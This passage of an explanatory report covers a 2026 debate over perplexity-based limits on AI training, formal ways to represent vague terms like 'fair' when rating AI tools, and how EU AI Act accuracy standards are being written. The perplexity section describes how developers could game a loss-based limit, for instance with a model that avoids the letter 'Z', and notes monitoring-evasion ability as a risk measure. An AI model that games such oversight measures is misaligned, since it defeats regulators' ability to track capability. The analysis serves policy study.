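A dispute in November and December 2026 shows how the same measure can suit one purpose and not another. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text consists of *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

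$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. Researchers usually measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and call its logarithm the pretraining loss.

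Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

OpenAI's models have been getting closer to that range quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 models on text from its own code that it had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026.

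Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss "an excellent research tool", partly because it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), summarises these drawbacks.

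Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards them for good results. The report compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
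| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Loss alone therefore can't rank models that have had different amounts of reinforcement learning. But these are older models, and the comparison doesn't show that a large fall in loss is harmless. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself listed progress outside pretraining as a difficulty and wanted other measurements as well.

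Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the figure through how they organise training or format the test. Under a limit, a developer would want a capable model to look worse at prediction. Larsen and colleagues suggest that somebody could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". If one token in 100 of the test text contained a "z", and the model gave each of these a probability of one in a million, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.13. That is most of a year's progress at OpenAI's recent rate, yet the model would be nearly as useful. Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe.

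Even honest developers can get different figures for equally good predictions. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16, while the second splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each and has a perplexity per token of 4. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies also test their models on their own code. Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders can compare only how fast the figures fall.

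His third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Both responses would weaken the connection between loss and capability, much as Goodhart's law predicts.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a broader set of rules. Kaplan also wants several measures, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These properties are closer to what people worry about, but each needs its own definition, and it is much harder to agree on how to measure a speed-up in research than on how to calculate perplexity.

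## Can a formal definition represent vagueness instead of removing it?

A formal definition can represent vagueness without drawing a single line between fair and unfair tools. It can give each tool a degree of fairness, leave borderline tools undecided, or rank one tool above another only where the comparison is clear. All of these methods still depend on choices, and a careless user can bring back an arbitrary line at a later step.

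Suppose the company compares three ranking tools and scores each from 0 to 1 on three properties.

| | Reliability | Fairness | Transparency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tool B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tool C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

### Degrees and rules for "and"

Lotfi Zadeh developed fuzzy logic in the 1960s for sets without sharp boundaries. Its basic device is a membership function, which gives each object a number from 0 (outside the set) to 1 (fully inside it), as *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) explains. The company could measure the gap *g*, in percentage points, between the interview rates of equally qualified women and men, and set

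$$\text{fair}(g) = 1 - \frac{g}{20} \quad \text{for gaps up to 20 points, and 0 beyond that}$$

A's gap of 10 points then gives it a fairness of 0.5, B's gap of 6 points gives 0.7, and C's gap of 12 points gives 0.4. A tool doesn't suddenly stop being fair when its gap grows by a tenth of a point.

The company wants a tool that is reliable, fair *and* transparent, so it needs a rule for combining the scores for these three properties. Fuzzy logicians represent "and" with rules called t-norms. In a t-norm, the order of the scores makes no difference, a perfect score on one property leaves the result for the others unchanged, and raising a score never lowers the result. Taking the minimum meets these conditions, and so does multiplying. Many assessors use the average, which doesn't meet them all.

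| Rule | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Product | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A scores higher than B by average and by product, but lower by minimum. The rankings differ because the three methods vary in how much they let strengths make up for weaknesses. A tool that scored 0 on fairness and 1 on the other two properties would average 0.67, the same as B. The minimum counts only the lowest score, so strengths can't make up for weaknesses, and A's reliability could fall from 0.95 to 0.5 without changing its result. The product is stricter than the average, but it shrinks as the list of properties grows. Ten scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, and counting one weakness under two headings lowers the product twice.

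*FLORA* (2025), which uses fuzzy logic to match databases, mentions another t-norm, the Łukasiewicz rule. For three properties, this rule adds the scores and subtracts 2, and any negative result becomes 0. A gets 0.25, while B and C both get 0, so the company couldn't use this rule to distinguish B from C.

Fuzzy systems often convert degrees of membership back into a single number. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes how such a system judges an online seller. It converts the number of positive reviews and the average rating into degrees to which labels such as "low" and "good" apply, applies rules to those labels, combines the results, and "defuzzifies" them into one trust value. If a buyer deals only with sellers above 0.6, a seller at 0.59 is excluded, just as with an ordinary threshold.

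### What every sharpening agrees on

Supervaluationists would consider every permissible place to draw the line and assert only what holds for all of them. Suppose the line for "fair" may be drawn anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. B is fair wherever in that range the line is drawn, while C is always unfair. A is fair if the line is at 0.5 or lower and unfair otherwise, so they would leave A undecided.

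This method preserves connections between claims, which fuzzy logic can lose. "A is fair and B isn't" is false on every sharpening, because B has the higher score. A fuzzy system that uses the minimum for "and" and subtracts from 1 for "not" gives the claim a degree of truth of 0.3, even though no cutoff could make it true.

The method also has the odd consequence that "A is fair or A isn't fair" is true although neither half is true. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) discusses this objection and an alternative, Strong Kleene logic, in which an "or" sentence is true only if at least one half is. But the consequence can be useful. If the company audits fair tools every year and unfair ones every month, it can conclude that A needs an audit within the year without deciding whether A is fair.

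List and colleagues treat sharpenings rather like voters and show what can go wrong if a claim has to hold on only most sharpenings instead of all of them. For example, three auditors might draw the lines for "fair" and "transparent" in different but permissible places.

| | "Fair" begins at | "Transparent" begins at | Is A fair? | Is A transparent? | Is A both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
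| Auditor 1 | 0.45 | 0.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| Auditor 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | yes | no | no |
| Auditor 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | | | yes | yes | no |

Each auditor is consistent, but the majority holds that A is fair, that A is transparent, and that A isn't both.

List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is the only way of combining sharpenings that meets five conditions:

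1. It works for every combination of consistent verdicts.
2. It accepts whatever follows logically from the claims it accepts.
3. If all the sharpenings agree about everything, it adopts their verdicts.
4. Its verdict on a sentence depends only on the sharpenings' verdicts on that sentence.
5. Every sharpening can make some difference.

The fourth condition is the easiest to question. Many assessors would naturally judge fairness and transparency separately, then use those verdicts to decide whether "A is fair and transparent" is true, and the condition rules this out. If we keep the first four conditions and also require every sentence to be either true or false, a single sharpening has to decide the truth of every sentence. That sharpening would match the hidden boundary that epistemicists believe in. The mathematics is closely related to Arrow's theorem on the limits of voting systems.

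Going by the majority of sharpenings is safe when only one vague word is involved and its sharpenings lie along one scale, but then it achieves little. If the possible thresholds for "fair" are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.65, a tool passes most of them exactly when it scores above 0.55, so the company could simply have set its threshold at 0.55.

Some software already reports disagreement between sharpenings. *DATUM* (2026), a system for answering questions about places, answers "contingent" when interpretations disagree and lists the verdict under each one. *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) suggests a similar approach for business terms such as "customer lifetime value". Reporting that A is fair if the line is at 0.5 or lower and not fair otherwise would give the company more information than reporting "undecided".

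### Comparing whole profiles

The company can also keep the three scores separate. It then ranks one tool above another only if the first is at least as good on every property and better on at least one, which economists call Pareto dominance. A and B both dominate C, although B only ties with C on transparency and scores higher on the other two properties. Neither A nor B dominates the other.

This explains why the average, the product and the minimum all put C last. If raising a score never lowers the total, a tool can't rank below one it dominates, but the two can tie, as B and C do under the Łukasiewicz rule.

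Dominance often leaves too many candidates. When *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* applied it to published results for language models, 11 of 21 models remained in TrustLLM and seven of eight in DecodingTrust, a similar set of tests. Scores also vary by chance. To account for this, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical test that compares models on several metrics at once (*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*).

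To narrow the set of candidate models, *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* proposes drawing many sets of weights at random and counting how often each model has the highest weighted total. When the sampling favored no property, GPT-4 won 44.9% of the draws on TrustLLM, and only five of the 21 models ever won. Because the method counts only first places, ERNIE scored 0% despite having the second-best plain average.

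About half of the undominated models never won, even after 100 million draws, and the paper concludes that we shouldn't classify such models as trustworthy. That conclusion goes too far, because the result depends on adding up weighted scores. Suppose three models have two scores each, (0.9, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.55, 0.55). Whatever the weights, one of the first two totals at least 0.6, so the balanced model never wins. A buyer who can't accept a score of 0.3 on either property would still choose the balanced model.

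### Where do the numbers come from?

People choose the weights rather than discovering them by testing a system. In *ComplAI* (2022), which adds up weighted scores into an "AI Trust factor", an organisation's own experts usually set them. If reliability and transparency count equally in the average, B overtakes A once fairness carries more than about 53% of the weight. The choice of weights can also change the ranking of real models. On DecodingTrust, Llama-2 came first with equal weights, but GPT-4 came first when each of three robustness scores counted for 20% and each of the other five scores for 8%.

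The degrees also need a source. According to *Applying Answer Set Programming with Fuzzy Membership Functions* (2026), developers fix membership functions in advance, for instance from expert knowledge or by machine learning. Learned functions still depend on whose judgements the data record. If the company decides that fairness reaches zero at a gap of 14 points instead of 20, A's fairness falls to 0.29 and B's to 0.57. Multiplying the degrees now puts B ahead of A, by 0.24 to 0.22, although neither tool has changed.

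Researchers can measure how much such choices matter. *ff4ERA* (2025) presents a fuzzy method for scoring the ethical risks of AI and reports that the weights and certainty factors set by experts affect its results most. The paper counts this in favour of the method's design, and it shows that the method responds to what experts enter. But it also means that a different panel could produce quite different risk scores. Dyoub and Lisi (2026), in *fEDM+*, acknowledge a related weakness in their earlier fuzzy model, which they had checked against only one ethical standard. A model that agrees with one standard can still conflict with another that reasonable people hold.

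Exact degrees can therefore bring back false precision. Under the original function, a gap of 10 points gives a fairness of 0.5 and a gap of 9.8 points gives 0.51. The company may have measured both gaps correctly, but its measurements don't show that fairness falls in a straight line. Degree theorists reply that the numbers are only a model, which is reasonable if the company avoids conclusions that depend on the model's arbitrary details. It can check by changing the weights and membership functions within sensible limits and keeping only the conclusions that still hold. A and B remain better than C under every change described above, but A doesn't always remain better than B.

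This check applies the supervaluationists' idea to the numbers, but somebody still has to choose the sensible limits, just as somebody has to decide where the borderline cases begin. Widening the range for "fair" to 0.35 to 0.75 makes its ends less controversial but leaves it undecided whether any of the three tools is fair. A narrower range gives more answers, but each is easier to dispute.

### Can we compare scores on different scales?

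The minimum rule ranks B above A because A's fairness, 0.5, is lower than B's transparency, 0.6. This assumes that a fairness score of 0.5 is worse than a transparency score of 0.6. Suppose a stricter assessor halves every transparency score, so that A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.3. The rule now ranks A first, although A's transparency score is still higher than B's by the same proportion.

The product is less sensitive to this, since halving one property's scores halves every tool's product and leaves the order unchanged. But moving the zero point can still change the order, as the 14-point example shows. Dominance is the safest rule here, because its result stays the same under any change of scale that keeps the tools in the same order on each property.

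Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI in safety-critical systems, tried to deal with this problem directly. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier et al., 2023) describes the programme's four-step method. Assessors arrange the relevant properties in a tree, choose a numerical evaluation for each, convert the results to a common scale from 0 (total absence of the property) to 1 (complete satisfaction), and combine them. The conversion is supposed to reflect stakeholders' preferences, so two groups with different preferences may need different scales.

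The last step could use a weighted sum, but this treats the properties as independent. Mattioli and colleagues point to the Choquet integral, which also gives weights to groups of properties. For A, the calculation starts with the lowest score, 0.5, which all three properties reach. It then adds each further rise in score, multiplied by the weight of the properties that reach it:

$$0.5 \times 1 + (0.8 - 0.5) \times w_{RT} + (0.95 - 0.8) \times w_{R}$$

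Here *w*<sub>R</sub> is the weight of reliability alone, and *w*<sub>RT</sub> is the weight of reliability and transparency together. If each property alone has a weight of 1/3 and each pair has a weight of 2/3, A gets 0.75, the same as its average. Suppose the company notices that the same documentation earns points for both reliability and transparency, and cuts that pair's weight to 1/3. A's total drops to 0.65 while B's stays at 0.67, so B comes first.

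The extra flexibility requires many more judgements, since three properties need six weights and eight need 254. In 2023, the programme's work on combining scores was still in progress, so the paper demonstrates individual metrics rather than a tested overall score. Mattioli and colleagues also think vague definitions needn't be a major obstacle in practice, because experienced engineers may know which thresholds are appropriate. That is plausible for a braking system's reliability but less so for fairness, because engineers have no special authority over what is fair.

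Some properties may have only an order. Reviewers might agree that one model is easier to interpret than another without being able to say by how much. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, point out that averaging makes no sense for such properties, and consider letting each metric vote on which of two models is better. This can produce a circle. On a test of formal logic, they compared three models by accuracy, speed and length of output:

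| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, which forms a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles and found them in 51 of 57 subjects. This shows that cycles can easily arise, but not how often they occur in typical comparisons. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects the researchers found that adding another model could reverse the order of two others.

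Voting works if the metrics are "single-peaked", meaning that the models can be lined up, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each metric's ratings peak at one point on the line and fall the further a model is from it. This held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested. An assessor can check for it before relying on a vote.

### A vague boundary or an unknown fact?

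A fairness score of 0.5 is different from a 0.5 probability of being fair. Tool A is a borderline case even though the company knows its gap exactly. Suppose that another tool, D, has hardly been used, and that its gap is equally likely to be 2 points or 16. D is then either clearly fair or clearly unfair, with a probability of 0.5 for each, and further testing would show which. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) distinguishes probability, which measures uncertainty about truth, from fuzzy logic, which represents imprecision of meaning.

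Degrees of truth and probabilities also follow different rules. The probability that D is both fair and unfair is 0, but a fuzzy system that uses the minimum gives "A is fair and A isn't fair" a degree of 0.5. Such a system can also calculate the degree of "fair and reliable" from the two separate degrees, but two separate probabilities don't determine the probability of both. If D has a 50% chance of being fair and a 50% chance of being reliable, its chance of being both could be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on how often the two go together.

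A company that confuses the two may make a poor decision. Tool A is certain to have a gap of 10 points, while tool D has an even chance of a gap of 16. A company that mainly wants to avoid a large gap should prefer A, but a score of 0.5 for both tools would hide this difference.

Vagueness and uncertainty can occur together. If a tool has a 60% chance of a 5-point gap and a 40% chance of a 9-point gap, then under the range of sharpenings above, it has a 60% chance of being clearly fair and a 40% chance of being borderline. Reporting both figures is better than merging them.

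*CRiDiT* (2026), a system for studying people's trust in AI while they use it, combines evidence that may conflict and expresses one of its scores as an expected probability of trustworthiness. This is a sensible way to handle incomplete evidence, but a 70% probability that a system is trustworthy has a clear meaning only if there is a fact about whether the system is trustworthy. Epistemicists think there is always such a fact, so they could use probability for vagueness too. Anyone else needs to fix what "trustworthy" means before calculating the probability that a system is trustworthy.

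### Formulas, contracts and written judgements

Several researchers have tried to define trustworthiness as a whole. Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, combine a system's intrinsic trustworthiness, *T*<sub>i</sub>, with the trustworthiness that people perceive, *T*<sub>p</sub>. The first is the share of the required qualities that the system actually has. The second depends on how well its behaviour matches what an observer expects, which in turn depends on such things as perceived transparency and human oversight. The overall score is

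$$T = \frac{1}{1 + |T_i - T_p|}$$

| System | *T*<sub>i</sub> | *T*<sub>p</sub> | *T* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, and people know it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Useless, and people know it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Good, but people distrust it | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Poor, but people trust it | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

The formula measures whether people's opinion of a system is accurate, not whether the system deserves trust, so a useless system gets a perfect score if everyone expects it to be useless. It also treats too much trust and too little as equally bad, though relying on a poor medical system may be far more dangerous than ignoring a good one.

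This scheme removes vagueness early, because someone must decide whether a system has each quality before counting it. A partly transparent system therefore has to count as either transparent or not. Bisconti and colleagues list seven limitations, including that expectations differ between people and cultures and that trustworthiness changes over time. They had not yet tested the model in experiments.

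*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* treats each capability that designers specify as a contract, and calls the full set of contracts a "trustworthiness profile". A contract might require accuracy above 90%, or no more than ten minutes of downtime at a time. Contracts like these are easy to inspect, although the paper notes that there is no universal standard for wording them.

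Another function turns performance on the contracts into a level of trustworthiness. In the paper's simplest example, where accuracy is the only contract, the level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is at least 70% but below 90%, and 0 if it is below 70%. A system with 89.9% accuracy therefore has the same level as one with 70%, and a lower level than one with 90%.

The paper uses these levels mainly to decide when two systems count as the same. In its hypothetical example, two parcel-sorting robots may differ in accuracy and safety but count as identical because they satisfy their contracts equally well overall. The managers in the example find this hard to accept, and a buyer who cares about safety would have good reason to agree and ask for the separate results. The paper supports its proposal with such illustrations and doesn't test how well the proposal works for assessors.

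The Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis and information systems in Germany chose not to calculate a total. In its assessment catalogue, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, divide trustworthiness into six dimensions, including fairness, reliability and transparency. They set no universal thresholds, because a figure that suits one application could be too strict or too lax for another. Instead, an assessor works through these steps:

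1. Rate the possible damage in each dimension as low, medium or high.
2. For medium and high ratings, analyse the risks and set objectives.
3. Choose criteria, with a target range for each metric, and justify them.
4. Record the measures taken and the test results.
5. Judge the remaining risks in each dimension, then weigh the dimensions against one another in writing.

An assessor can accept that a system misses a target if the gap is small and unavoidable, for instance because closing it would make the system easier to attack. This leaves room for borderline cases, and readers can see the reasons for a verdict. However, two careful assessors may reach different verdicts on the same system, and no formula can determine which is right.

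The catalogue itself draws one consequential boundary, since the assessor needn't examine a dimension any further if the possible damage in it is low. For fairness, the difference between low and medium depends partly on whether the output relates to a person, "even if only in a broader sense". The catalogue gives personalised advertising as an example of low and speech recognition as an example of medium. If software shows an advertisement for sales jobs mostly to men, the possible damage could count as either, and the assessor has to decide which before measuring anything.

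## Who settles the meaning when a law or standard leaves it open?

When a law says only that a system must be "appropriately" accurate, several parties decide in turn what that means. Legislators choose the word, a committee drafts guidance, the vendor picks accuracy figures, and an inspector or judge may reject those figures. Each can narrow the word's meaning or leave the difficult decisions to the next.

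### Hart's core and margin

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of open legal terms, in a 1958 article and in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a private car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called the clear cases the core of the term's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He described this openness to doubtful cases as "open texture", a phrase he took from Waismann.

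Hart thought that even careful drafting would leave some of a law's meaning open. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled too. If they ban vehicles to keep a park quiet, they may never have considered whether to accept some noise so that children can play in toy cars. When the question arises, a judge has to choose, and in Hart's view that choice makes a little new law. Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases usually have a right answer, which the judge has to find using legal principles. On either view, a vendor can't be sure of the answer until a court decides.

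Lon Fuller questioned the core as well. He asked whether the ban on vehicles in the park would keep out a working military truck that local people wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but excluding it seems not to serve the rule's purpose. Fuller concluded that we need to know a rule's purpose even in supposedly clear cases. His example is a good one, though such cases are rare.

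"Appropriate" has a much smaller core than "vehicle". A melanoma detector that never finds a melanoma is surely not appropriately accurate, but few other cases are that easy. Hart noted that legislators sometimes use very general terms like this on purpose, such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, and let an agency fill in the details for each industry. With "due care", they leave the details to the courts.

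### Exact rules or open standards?

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Drive at no more than 50 km/h" is a rule, and "drive carefully" is a standard. (Technical standards, like those of ISO, are something else, so "open standard" here means the lawyers' kind.)

Suppose a law required every melanoma detector to have a sensitivity of at least 90%. Vendors would know in advance whether they complied. But the law would ban a detector with 89% sensitivity even on an island with no dermatologist, where the alternative is no check. It would also allow a detector with 91% sensitivity that missed nearly every melanoma on dark skin. A standard that left the required performance open would let an authority decide both cases sensibly, but vendors might learn the decision only after years of work.

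In 1992, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and open standards. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to work out its content beforehand, while an open standard costs more each time somebody applies it. If finding a good threshold costs €2 million, and each assessment without one costs an extra €50,000, the rule becomes cheaper after 40 assessments. If technical progress makes the threshold obsolete after ten assessments, the open standard is cheaper. This favours rules for common, stable products, but many AI systems are neither common nor stable.

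Legislators can also combine the two, as the European Union does. They can keep the duty open and promise that anyone who follows a detailed technical document will normally count as meeting it.

### One phrase on its way through the EU

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act gives no metric or threshold. This is normal for EU product law. The European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that since 1985 such laws have set out only "essential requirements" and left technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

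| Who decides | What they settle | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legislators | High-risk systems need an "appropriate" level | Metrics and thresholds |
| The Commission, in its request | What "accuracy" covers, and that risks matter | How to measure it for each use |
| The standards committee | Probably how to choose, test and document metrics | How good is good enough |
| The provider | The figures for one system | Whether an authority will accept them |
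| An authority or court | Whether that system complies | Most other systems |

The Commission first asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023 and revised its request in June 2025. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that "accuracy" in the request means a system's ability to do the job its designers intended, and that the request includes a warning not to confuse this with statistical accuracy. So the word in the law is broader than the metric of the same name. A provider that reported only the share of correct answers could misunderstand its duty, even though it used the word as its own field does.

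According to Tamponi and colleagues, the request also calls for concrete specifications that people can verify, with at least a range of technical options and guidance on applying them. It allows for specifications for particular fields. The Commission's own research centre, however, recommended a small number of requirements for all sectors that would still be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues think this combination is hardly feasible. It is difficult to write one requirement that covers both exam marking and tumour detection and also specifies which test to run.

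The relevant draft is prEN 18229 ("pr" marks a draft European standard), and its structure has kept changing. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, describes a Part 2 on accuracy and robustness, with a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed Part 2 as transparency, between parts on logging and human oversight, and had no part on accuracy or robustness among the main drafts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a Part 4 that covers only accuracy and isn't specific to any sector. Cybersecurity has a separate draft, prEN 18282.

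Even the standards catalogues are not fully up to date. The German standards body DIN's entry for Part 2 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its abstract is about transparency.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to specify how to select, measure and document metrics, but not what score is acceptable. European standards committees usually avoid hard questions of value, and researchers don't agree on acceptable error rates across fields.

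The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, then makes these choices. In most cases it may assess its own system. It has to list and justify its metrics and state the expected accuracy overall and for the groups the system is meant for.

A provider doesn't have to follow a harmonised standard, but has a strong reason to. Once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission's FAQ, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the system breaks the law.

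Suppose the final standard requires a provider to choose a threshold, justify it and record the reasons. A provider follows these steps and chooses 80% sensitivity for its melanoma detector. That threshold would then be presumed appropriate under the law, even though neither the law nor the standard specifies a level. An authority could still challenge the figure, but it would have to argue from the word "appropriate" alone against a documented procedure.

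National market surveillance authorities check systems after they go on sale and can impose fines of up to €15 million. If a provider contests a decision, the case goes to court, and national courts can ask the EU's Court of Justice what the law means. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal form part of EU law, so it can interpret those too. No court has yet ruled on what "appropriate level of accuracy" means.

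### Where things stand in late 2026

The standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026. Only one harmonised standard for the Act has appeared, EN 18286. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). EN 18286 covers providers' quality management, or how a company organises its work, so a vendor can follow it and still not know how accurate its detector has to be.

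Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include employment and so probably cover the ranking tool. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. They will then deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. But they may publish a badly worded definition unchanged even if someone points it out during the enquiry, and that definition will have legal effects if the Commission cites the standard.

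### Who sits on the committee?

If the committee narrows the meaning of "appropriate", it matters who its members are. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies are helping to write the rules for their own products. The group counted 143 members of the joint committee on AI and found that 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, about 55% together (reported in Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Some company representation is hard to avoid, because companies employ many of the people who know how to test AI systems. The count also doesn't establish that these members bent any particular definition.

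Outsiders can't easily check the work on AI standards or who is doing it. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that confidentiality requirements apply to ongoing projects. When a campaign group asked which organisations the experts work for, the European Commission said it held no documents showing this.

The group complained to the European Ombudsman. In its reply, the European Commission said that seven of its officials observe the committee's work and that it reviews each finished standard before citing it. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that fits the law and followed the proper procedure. This division of labour is sensible for a standard on cable thickness but works less well for one on accuracy, where the technical content may include a decision about which patients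 a detector is allowed to miss.

In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission's review is meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

### Users meet the open terms first

Before a company asks whether its system is accurate enough, it has to work out whether Article 15 applies. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how people approach this question, using an online questionnaire they built to lead users to one of the Act's risk categories. Of the 78 employees of a large international company who used it, 11 were observed as they each applied it to a real AI project, and 67 worked alone.

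Some participants in the observed group couldn't tell whether their product was an "AI system". Others had trouble with "safety component", a term that can determine whether a system is high-risk. The Act defines it differently from the EU's rules on machinery, so an experienced engineer could apply the wrong definition without noticing. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them reported trouble telling whether another EU law already required an outside body to check their product, which is hard because any of 20 laws could apply.

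In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system, but these rely partly on another vague term. They exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, and, as Schnitzer and colleagues observe, they don't define "limited capacity".

People did better when they knew exactly what their system was for, and they looked up definitions and examples more often than any other help. The study measured behaviour and opinions, so it doesn't show how often people chose the wrong category. All the participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees, and a small firm might find the task harder.

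The questionnaire's designers also interpreted the law when they turned the legal definition of an AI system into a question about making decisions "with some autonomy". Two legal experts checked the questions, but most users will never compare them with the Act.

### Standards in layers

Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards that would be more specific without requiring a separate one for every product. The top layer would hold principles and vocabulary for all AI systems. Below it, standards for each field would list the changes that systems in that field are likely to face, sorted by use, data and type of model. A repository would collect recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could add new methods and report what worked. It would also cover regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under an authority's supervision.

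For the melanoma detector, the top layer might require the vendor to state which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and under which changes. The layer for skin imaging could then list changes in camera, lighting and skin type. The repository could point to a test that uses phone photographs, with a warning that the test works badly for some phones. Two vendors following this scheme would at least answer the same questions.

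The proposal deals well with context dependence, and the repository should help with unforeseen cases, since people can update it faster than a standard. The proposal helps less with setting thresholds. Experts on skin imaging can agree that lighting matters and still disagree about how many extra missed melanomas are acceptable in poor light. Tamponi and colleagues want guidance on thresholds in each field, but somebody still has to judge what is acceptable.

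There are also practical worries. A committee that has missed its deadlines for general standards would have many more standards to write. Vendors might recommend tests that their own products pass, so an independent reviewer would have to check the entries. A health chatbot that also gives diet advice and sells vitamins could belong to several fields, so the meaning of "field" would also be open.

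### Auditors before standards

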